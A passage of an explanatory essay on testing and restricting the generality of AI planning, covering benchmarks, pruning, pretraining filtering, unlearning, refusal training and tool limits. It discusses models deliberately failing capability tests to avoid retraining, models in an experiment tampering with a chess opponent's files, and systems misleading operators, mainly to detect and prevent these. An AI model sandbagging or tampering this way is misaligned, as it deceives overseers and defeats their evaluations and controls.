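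These gaps may come from something other than weak planning. In OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks occurred in 75% of the failures examined. A model might choose the right button and still miss it. METR doubted that inaccurate clicking explained the poor results on WebArena, where models can work from a web page's underlying structure. Researchers could separate planning errors from clicking errors by having the model name each action and reliable software carry it out.

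The scale may also distort comparisons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 software tasks and found that difficulty for AI models hardly changes as tasks lengthen from two minutes to 30, but rises steadily beyond that. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of computer use, a model with a two-minute horizon there could be closer to its level in programming than a comparison of its two time horizons would indicate.

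Horizons are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under two hours to over 20. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors would not create a fortyfold gap between two domains on their own, but they could make a true gap of about eightfold look that large if they raised the horizon in one domain and lowered it in the other.

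Some planning is hard to put on this scale because a program can't check the result. Newsroom America describes two judgment tasks that METR included in the November update. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The first of these tasks is close to designing an experiment, which Yudkowsky considered a form of planning that would make an AI more general. Models with long horizons in programming still did this task badly, which is evidence that skill at planning software projects doesn't fully carry over. That evidence is weaker if the same staff would also have found few human designs useful. Epoch AI, a research group, also found that recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may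 not extend to work that is harder to check.

### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Models that are good at one hard task are usually good at others, as they would be if planning were a single ability. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI relies on these correlations to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

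Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the fewest dimensions that could explain the differences between models' benchmark scores. One dimension explained about half of the variation, and models that scored higher on it did better on all the main benchmarks. Epoch filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have exaggerated that share.

A second, much weaker dimension distinguished models that were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics from the rest. It was named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Those models dated from 2024 and 2025, before Claude's results on the Riemann hypothesis.

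Epoch AI describes two situations that would produce a strong common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, but developers do it all because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch counts Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

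An example with invented numbers shows how strong the correlation can be in a contingent world. Suppose planning deliveries and negotiating use completely separate machinery, but developers work on both, and each average score rises by 20 points a year. Individual models vary around these averages, independently for each skill, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The two scores will then correlate at about 0.89 across models released evenly over five years, but not at all among models released in the same year.

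This is a problem for benchmark data because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Comparing only models of similar age would help, but a company with more computing power and better engineers can also improve many separate abilities at once.

Researchers can establish whether a model uses the same mechanism for two tasks only by changing the model itself, through training or by disabling some of its components. Even a perfect correlation between scores on the two tasks across models would not prove it. Expensive phones tend to have better cameras and better speakers, but breaking a phone's camera doesn't affect its speaker.

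The common factor still helps with prediction. A developer should expect a general-purpose model that does very well on most benchmarks to do well in many untested domains. The prediction is less reliable for unusual tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of Epoch's index on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Applying the correlation to a deliberately specialised system would also be unsafe, because the data come mostly from general-purpose models.

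### Absent abilities and unused ones

A model may fail in an unfamiliar domain because it can't plan there or because the test doesn't elicit that ability. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by measuring how much help the model needs to succeed. They can start with a clearer prompt and a few worked examples, then give it tools and let it reason for longer. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Gemini sometimes reached its reasoning limit, so a higher limit might have prevented some of its failures.

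Researchers should choose the best prompts and tools using one set of problems and measure performance on another. Otherwise, they might gradually put the solutions into the prompt. METR separates the two for time horizons, using a small set of tasks to set up each model and a larger, separate set to measure its performance.

If prompting fails, a short course of fine-tuning may work. Suppose the firm's delivery model solves only 5% of hospital problems, but after training on 20 worked examples it solves 60%. Twenty examples are unlikely to have taught it to plan from nothing. To check, researchers could train a comparison model of the same size and design that had never learned anything about hospitals or scheduling. If *m* is the number of examples the tested model needs to reach 60% and *k* is the number the comparison model needs, the share of training it saves is

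1 − *m*/*k*

If the tested model needs 20 examples and the comparison model needs 2,000, the saving is 99%, and the tested model probably already had most of the ability. If the comparison model also needs only 20, the saving is zero, and the ability may have been absent from both models but very easy to acquire. The second result is hardly more reassuring to someone who relies on the model being narrow, because anyone with 20 examples could remove the limit.

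A good comparison model is hard to obtain. Leaving a subject out of pretraining requires training a new model from scratch, which is very expensive at frontier scale, and the model can still learn much of the subject from related texts. Small models are easier to train this way, but they may need many more examples simply because they are small.

Learning speed can also reveal transfer that test scores miss. Rover was one of the domains where Belcamino and colleagues' model failed. One could train that model on Rover problems, and separately train a copy of the original model that had no planning training. If their model needed far fewer examples to learn Rover, its training on the ten domains would have taught it something general. Worked examples would suit this test better than reinforcement learning, which can't improve a model that never solves a problem.

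### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may solve fewer problems than it can, perhaps because it expects developers to restrict or retrain it if it does well. Failure is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability, but success is still evidence of ability as long as the model didn't cheat.

The more likely a model is to fail a test on purpose, the weaker a failure is as evidence that it lacks the ability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can plan a fraud. A model with this ability fails the test 5% of the time when it tries its best, and a model without it fails 95% of the time. After a failure, the developer's estimate that the model has the ability should fall to 5%. But if there is a 30% chance that a capable model would fail deliberately, the estimate should fall only to 26%.

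Written reasoning can provide some evidence of whether a model is failing on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. However, a model may not write down its reasons, and an outside evaluator has to trust the company's answers.

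Developers can also disguise tests as ordinary work, or look for odd patterns, such as a model failing easy problems but solving harder ones of the same kind. Fine-tuning on correct plans is a stronger check, because it trains the model to produce good answers whether or not it was holding back. If its score jumps after a handful of examples, the earlier failures were weak evidence of what it could do.

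A model needs planning ability to fail a planning test on purpose. To hide its skill at planning frauds, it has to recognise the test, predict how developers would react to its score and choose its answers accordingly. A small model that produces aimless plans in every new domain probably can't do this, so its failures are fairly good evidence that its planning is narrow. But a frontier model that can run a research project for a day and a half might be able to, so developers have much less reason to be reassured when it fails.

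## How the scope of a model's planning can be restricted

If the haulage firm's tests show that its model can plan much more than deliveries, the firm can try to remove the extra ability, train the model not to use it, or limit what the model can see and do. Almost all the experiments on these methods measure a model's knowledge or which topics it will discuss, so any estimate of how well they would restrict planning is partly guesswork.

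### Training on one domain from the start

The simplest way to get a narrow planner is to train a network only on the task it should plan in. Chess engines and the Sokoban networks are narrow because they were trained this way, and they show that the method works for planning in games. It may not work for every skill, since Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a narrow skill that networks learned only with broader training.

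They invented a task with strings of ones and zeros. Each string had 64 task bits and four control bits that indicated which task bits mattered. In a simple problem, one control bit was on, and the network had to determine whether a particular group of four task bits contained an odd or an even number of ones. In the composite problem, all four control bits were on, and the network had to do the same for the 16 bits in all four groups combined. Changing any one of the 16 bits changes the answer, so a network that uses only 15 of them does no better than chance. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four.

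The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the simple problems and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite problem within two billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. When networks were trained on the composite problem alone, none of the 40 learned it within two billion examples. This is probably because a network trained on the mixture can learn the four small groups first and then combine their results. Networks with two hidden layers, which can do this in two stages, learned much faster than networks with one.

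This supports Yudkowsky's view that training for one hard job can require skills that are useful elsewhere. But the broader training covered only the parts of the composite skill. A developer who knew the parts of delivery planning could train a network on finding routes, loading vans and scheduling drivers, and leave out persuasion. Leaving it out would be harder for a job like running a company, which partly consists of predicting how people will react. The developer also couldn't remove that part after training, because the larger skill would depend on it.

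Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and don't know how common such effects are in real work. They point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad body of text.

### Cutting down a general model

A developer could instead train a model broadly and then delete the parts the job doesn't require. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two unrelated composite problems. They pruned each network by deleting the neurons that mattered least to the first problem. The two skills often shared neurons, so the second skill partly returned after a little retraining. The amount of overlap varied between networks.

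The researchers got a better result by first training the network further on the wanted problem with a penalty on its weights, the adjustable numbers that connect its neurons:

penalty = λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θ_i²)

Here θ_i is a single weight, *g* is the group of weights belonging to one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron adds nothing to the penalty only if all its weights are zero, so training tends to zero out whole neurons that the target problem doesn't need. After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could not recover the second skill, no matter how many neurons they deleted.

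The researchers also tested pruning on more natural tasks. Pruning a general digit recogniser into a small network that recognises handwritten even digits took fewer examples than training a new network or teaching one to imitate the general recogniser. Pruning also seemed the most efficient way to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, into a specialist in Python code. But deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python, which suggests that the model had no distinct set of Python neurons.

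The researchers did not test what else the pruned language model could still do, so they don't know whether it became narrow or only smaller. They also acknowledge that the approach depends on how general models work. If a model's generality comes from a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to keep some and discard the rest. If it comes from a single algorithm, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be hard to build.

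### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

Developers can also remove one subject from a general model's training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, using a list of key terms to find relevant documents and, in one version, a small classifier to review some of the matches. The stricter version removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

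The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about the subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times better than safeguards added after training.

Filtering does more harm to the abilities a developer wants to keep when the unwanted subject is close to a wanted one. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They deleted individual tokens, because a page about farming may contain one sentence about disease. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered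 model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than normal in biology.

### Whether removed knowledge comes back

Filtering requires training a new model, which is expensive. Unlearning is cheaper because it modifies an existing model. A common method, RMU, trains the model to produce random internal activity in response to text on the unwanted subject, while processing other text much as before. But RMU is easier to reverse than filtering. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU.

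Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering harder to reverse. They removed medical documents from the pretraining text, but after every 50 steps of ordinary training, they trained the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows the results for a model with about a billion parameters. The first two columns give the increase in error on medical and biology questions compared with an unfiltered model. The last column gives the amount of medical text needed to train the model to predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered one.

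| | Medical error | Biology error | Text needed to undo it (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU did the most damage to the model's medical answers, yet fine-tuning reversed it almost as quickly as it reversed document filtering alone. A developer who tested the models only before fine-tuning would have thought RMU was the most thorough method. Suppression during pretraining took 20 times as much text to undo as filtering alone, and it harmed the model's performance in biology less than RMU. But undoing it still took only 2.09 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the text used in pretraining, so anyone able to fine-tune the model could do this.

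These figures seem to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models withstood 300 million tokens, but the two studies used different subjects and models and measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of the missing subject, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical articles, which it can partly improve by picking up their vocabulary and style. In Glarou and Jaggi's longest fine-tuning runs, the suppressed models still did worse than the filtered ones on medical questions well after catching up with them at predicting articles.

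### Confining an ability to chosen parameters

Normally, any training example can change any of a network's parameters. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) describes a training method that lets the developer choose which examples can change which parameters. A developer could reserve one block of the network for examples about fraud and set that block's parameters to zero after training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a version that also switches the block off whenever the network trains on material the developer wants it to learn, so the rest of the network learns to work without the block.

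With this method, the developer may not have to find every relevant example. Cloud and colleagues labelled only a limited part of the data and report that abilities still ended up in the chosen region. They also used the method to confine different behaviours of a reinforcement learning agent to different modules. This test is closer to planning than the tests on medicine and biology, because an agent has to choose actions.

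The developer has to decide what to confine before training begins, so the method can't restrict a model that has already been trained. It also can't cleanly separate two abilities that rely on the same internal mechanisms.

### Removing knowledge without removing planning

If a model uses the same planner across domains, filtering a domain out of its training data would remove that domain's objects and rules but leave the planner. Someone could then supply the missing rules in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the missing biology when it appeared in the prompt. A search tool could also put it there.

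A PDDL domain file does the same for planning. Gemini solved nearly all the renamed Spanner problems, apparently from the rules alone. A model with similar abilities that had never read about hospitals might therefore plan bed assignments well if a user gave it a page of rules.

Gradient routing could fail in the same way. If examples about fraud can change only the reserved block, that block may learn about victims and bank transfers but rely on a search ability that the rest of the network learned from examples about deliveries. Setting the block to zero would then remove the knowledge but not the search ability. Researchers could check for this by reserving a block for a newly invented domain, removing the block after training and then giving the model the domain's rules. If the model planned well in that domain again, removing the block would have removed only knowledge. None of these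 studies ran such a test.

Removing knowledge from a model should offer the most protection in domains whose rules are long or hard to write down. Anyone can explain in a page how to assign hospital beds, but successful fraud depends on knowing how different people react to different messages. Text about how people react is very common, including in novels and customer emails, so filtering it out would remove much of what makes a language model useful.

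### Training a model to decline other work

The firm could leave the model's abilities intact and train it to refuse any request that isn't about deliveries. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared several ways to do this. In one experiment, they tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model accept only mathematics and programming problems. They tested it with off-topic requests, some of kinds it had been trained to refuse and others of new kinds.

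| | Wanted requests refused | Familiar off-topic requests refused | New off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction alone | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Separate classifier | 4% | 100% | 93% |

Telling the model to stay on topic did little. Fine-tuning worked on familiar requests but missed almost half of the new ones. In other experiments, it improved when the training included more varied examples. Circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the model's internal activity on unwanted requests, did best on new requests but also rejected some wanted ones. Yunis and colleagues found this method difficult to tune. A classifier examines the model's internal activity and decides whether to accept the request.

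Collecting examples of everything a model should refuse is difficult because the list is endless. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a filter that learns only from requests within the domain and rejects or redirects requests outside it. The paper warns that such a filter could wrongly refuse some groups of users more often than others and still let unwanted requests through.

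These experiments tested whether a model recognises the topic of a request, which tells us little about the plans it makes for requests it accepts. A customer might ask the dispatch model to get a late wedding cake accepted at the door. This is a delivery request, but the model's plan could include lying to the bride's family. The model also keeps its other abilities, so someone who gets around the refusal can use it as a general planner.

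### A bound on off-topic answers

Testing a finite number of requests can't prove that a model's refusals will hold against every request. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical guarantee that holds for every possible prompt. It relies on a second, much smaller language model, called the guide, trained only on text within the domain.

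Suppose a user sends a prompt *x* and the main model produces an answer *y* that is *N* tokens long. Let *L*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the main model gives this answer to this prompt, and let *G*(*y*) be the probability that the guide would produce the same text without seeing any prompt. The system releases the answer only if

log₂(*L*(*y*|*x*) / *G*(*y*)) ≤ *kN*

where *k* sets how strict the system is. If the answer fails, the main model tries again, up to *T* times, and then the system declines to answer. An answer that passes has a probability of at most 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*) on each try, so the probability that the whole system gives that answer is

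*M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ *T* · 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side. However cleverly a user words a request, the bound stays the same.

For example, suppose an answer has 20 tokens, *k* is 2 and the system makes one attempt. If the guide gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 1/64 on average, *G*(*y*) is 2^−120 and the bound is 2^−80, or less than one in a trillion trillion. If the guide gives each token of an on-topic answer a probability of 1/4, *G*(*y*) is 2^−40 and the bound is 1, which is no restriction.

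The guarantee bounds the probability of each off-topic answer separately. There are so many of these answers that adding up their bounds gives no useful limit on the total probability of going off topic. If each of a million answers has a bound of one in 100,000, the bounds add up to 10, which is no limit, since a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues also can't list every forbidden answer, so they check a sample and use the highest bound in it as the system's certificate.

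The researchers tested the method on medical questions, with an 8-billion-parameter model and a guide about a fortieth of its size. Without restrictions, the main model scored 73.4% on a standard test. Requiring a certificate of one in 100,000 lowered the score to 66.7%, and requiring one in ten billion lowered it to 47.7%, because the system rejected more correct answers.

The guide's main weakness is that it doesn't take the question as input. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot for which "Once a year" is a normal answer. The guide would accept that answer even if the user had asked how often to shower. For a planner, the guide could likewise accept "Collect the parcel at nine and leave it by the side door" as an ordinary delivery instruction, even when the plan is to steal the parcel. Because the bound restricts a plan's wording, it could stop a delivery model from writing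 an essay on fraud but not from using deliveries to commit fraud.

### Limits on tools, information and time

Developers can limit what a model does from the outside without knowing how it stores its abilities. The language models that tampered with an opposing chess program in an experiment could do so only because they had access to its files. If the interface had accepted only chess moves, they would have had to play the game instead. Similarly, the haulage firm could let its model write only to the delivery schedule, and use a program to reject anything other than a van, a driver, a stop and a time.

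With this restriction, the firm loses some of what it wanted from a general model, which can no longer phone a customer or reorder a missing part. The schedule can still cause harm because drivers will follow it. Yudkowsky told Ngo that every AI output has effects in the world, whatever its developers call it. The restriction helps most when people or programs can check each permitted action without understanding the whole plan.

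Limiting information is harder. The firm can keep customer emails away from the model, but then its plans may not account for a closed bridge. The firm also can't remove what the model learned in pretraining. Filtering the pretraining data can keep information out of the model, but someone can still supply that information later. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining several defences, but none of the combinations they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing information.

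A limit on running time also restricts planning directly. A one-hour limit would have ended Claude's August mathematics session long before it produced a result. But models work much faster than people, so an hour may be enough for a plan that would take a person several days. A model can also use a short session to start something that continues after the session ends, such as a program.

### Reasoning within one domain at a time

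In his online novel, Yudkowsky proposes limits on how a system thinks as well as on what it can reach. A fictional civilisation in the novel, called dath ilan, works out how to build a limited AI in an emergency. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces the novel's list of these limits. A system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off.

One of his principles, "Domaining", is that the system should learn only what its task requires and should do most of its searching within one domain at a time. He writes that "cross-domain reasoning is where a lot of the threats come from." A system designing a tiny mechanical gripper, for example, shouldn't be reasoning about its operators. It could then be excellent at engineering without having an opportunity to discover that misleading its operators would get the design approved faster.

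Yudkowsky wants each search to be encapsulated, in the sense used for modules. Fodor's argument implies that this would have a drawback, since a dispatcher who thinks only about roads will forget the cup final.

Several of his other principles would support this one:

- The task has limits in space, time, knowledge and effort, and the system stops looking once it has an adequate solution.
- Separate copies of the system handle separate stages, and none looks beyond the end of its own stage.
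- The system doesn't model other minds in detail.
- Any machine or plan it makes includes its own off-switch.

The last of these deals with programs that outlast a session. The second is the easiest to try with language models today. One copy of a model could choose routes and another could assign drivers, each with access only to its own files. But both copies would still have everything they learned in pretraining, so the separation would limit what they read but not what they could reason about. A coordinator would also have to divide up the work and combine the results, and as with Drexler's bounded services, it would have to plan across all the stages.

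Before publishing his list, Yudkowsky challenged readers in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* to write their own. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied with 15 ideas written in about 40 minutes. Some would limit how much a system plans, for instance by penalising each step of reasoning, lightly at first but soon steeply, so that long searches stop being worthwhile. Others would limit the reach of its goals, for example by penalising the system if its actions become closely linked to distant parts of the world, as they would if it started gathering resources there. Kulveit also suggested rewarding a system for having separate modules that exchange human-readable messages, which would make it easier to check whether one domain's planning was drawing on another's.

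Kulveit's third idea was an AI whose final goal is to stop existing, and whose easiest way to achieve that is to complete its task. A commenter objected that a strong enough AI might destroy the world so that nobody could build it again. Any limit written as a goal carries a similar risk, because a capable planner might satisfy it in a way its designers never considered. Withholding a tool avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on how the planner interprets a goal.

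Paul Christiano doubted that such lists are much use, since it isn't clear what to do with a list of desired properties. He thought researchers should look instead for features of how a system is built or operates that would produce those properties. His criticism seems fair for reasoning in one domain at a time, because nobody has shown how to train a network to do it, and the idea hasn't been tested on planning or anything else.

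### Whether a safe system would be too weak

The main objection to all these methods is that a system narrow enough to be safe would be too weak to do the most valuable work. Michaud and colleagues observe that the best AI systems in any domain today are general, and their experiment gives a reason this might sometimes be unavoidable. Yudkowsky's account of science gives another, since the ability to design experiments is useful in many domains.

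Some valuable work, such as writing formal proofs and predicting how proteins fold, takes place in domains with known rules. One reply to Yudkowsky's challenge suggested giving an AI an accurate model of how electrons behave in crystals and having it search for better superconductors. Such a system could search as powerfully as its developers liked without learning anything about people. Scientists would still have to make the material and test it.

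The objection is much stronger when nobody can write down the rules in advance. A system that runs a company or investigates a new disease has to learn the rules as it goes, and some of what it learns will be about people. Even then, Yudkowsky doesn't think a system has to think about everything to be useful. He told Ngo that if anyone finds a workable way to make powerful AI safe, he expects it to consist mostly of keeping the system from thinking about dangerous topics it doesn't need. He considered a system that designs nanotechnology less dangerous than one that models human psychology in detail. But he worries that nobody knows how to impose such restrictions on a system that powerful.

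Pruning might avoid part of the problem, because a model could learn from broad training and then lose the abilities its job doesn't require. However, its developer would first have to build and store the general model, and would still have to control it, even if the pruned version were safe for the haulage firm to use.

Restrictions that rely on people mainly slow the work down. Suppose a research project would take a person 2,000 hours, and an unrestricted model could finish it in ten. A restricted version stops 200 times for a person to check its work and pass it to the next stage, and each stop takes half an hour. The project now takes 110 hours, 11 times as long as with the unrestricted model but still 18 times faster than the person. A hospital looking for a better treatment would probably be delighted. A company whose competitors use unrestricted models might not accept the delay,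 even if the restricted system could do all the same work.
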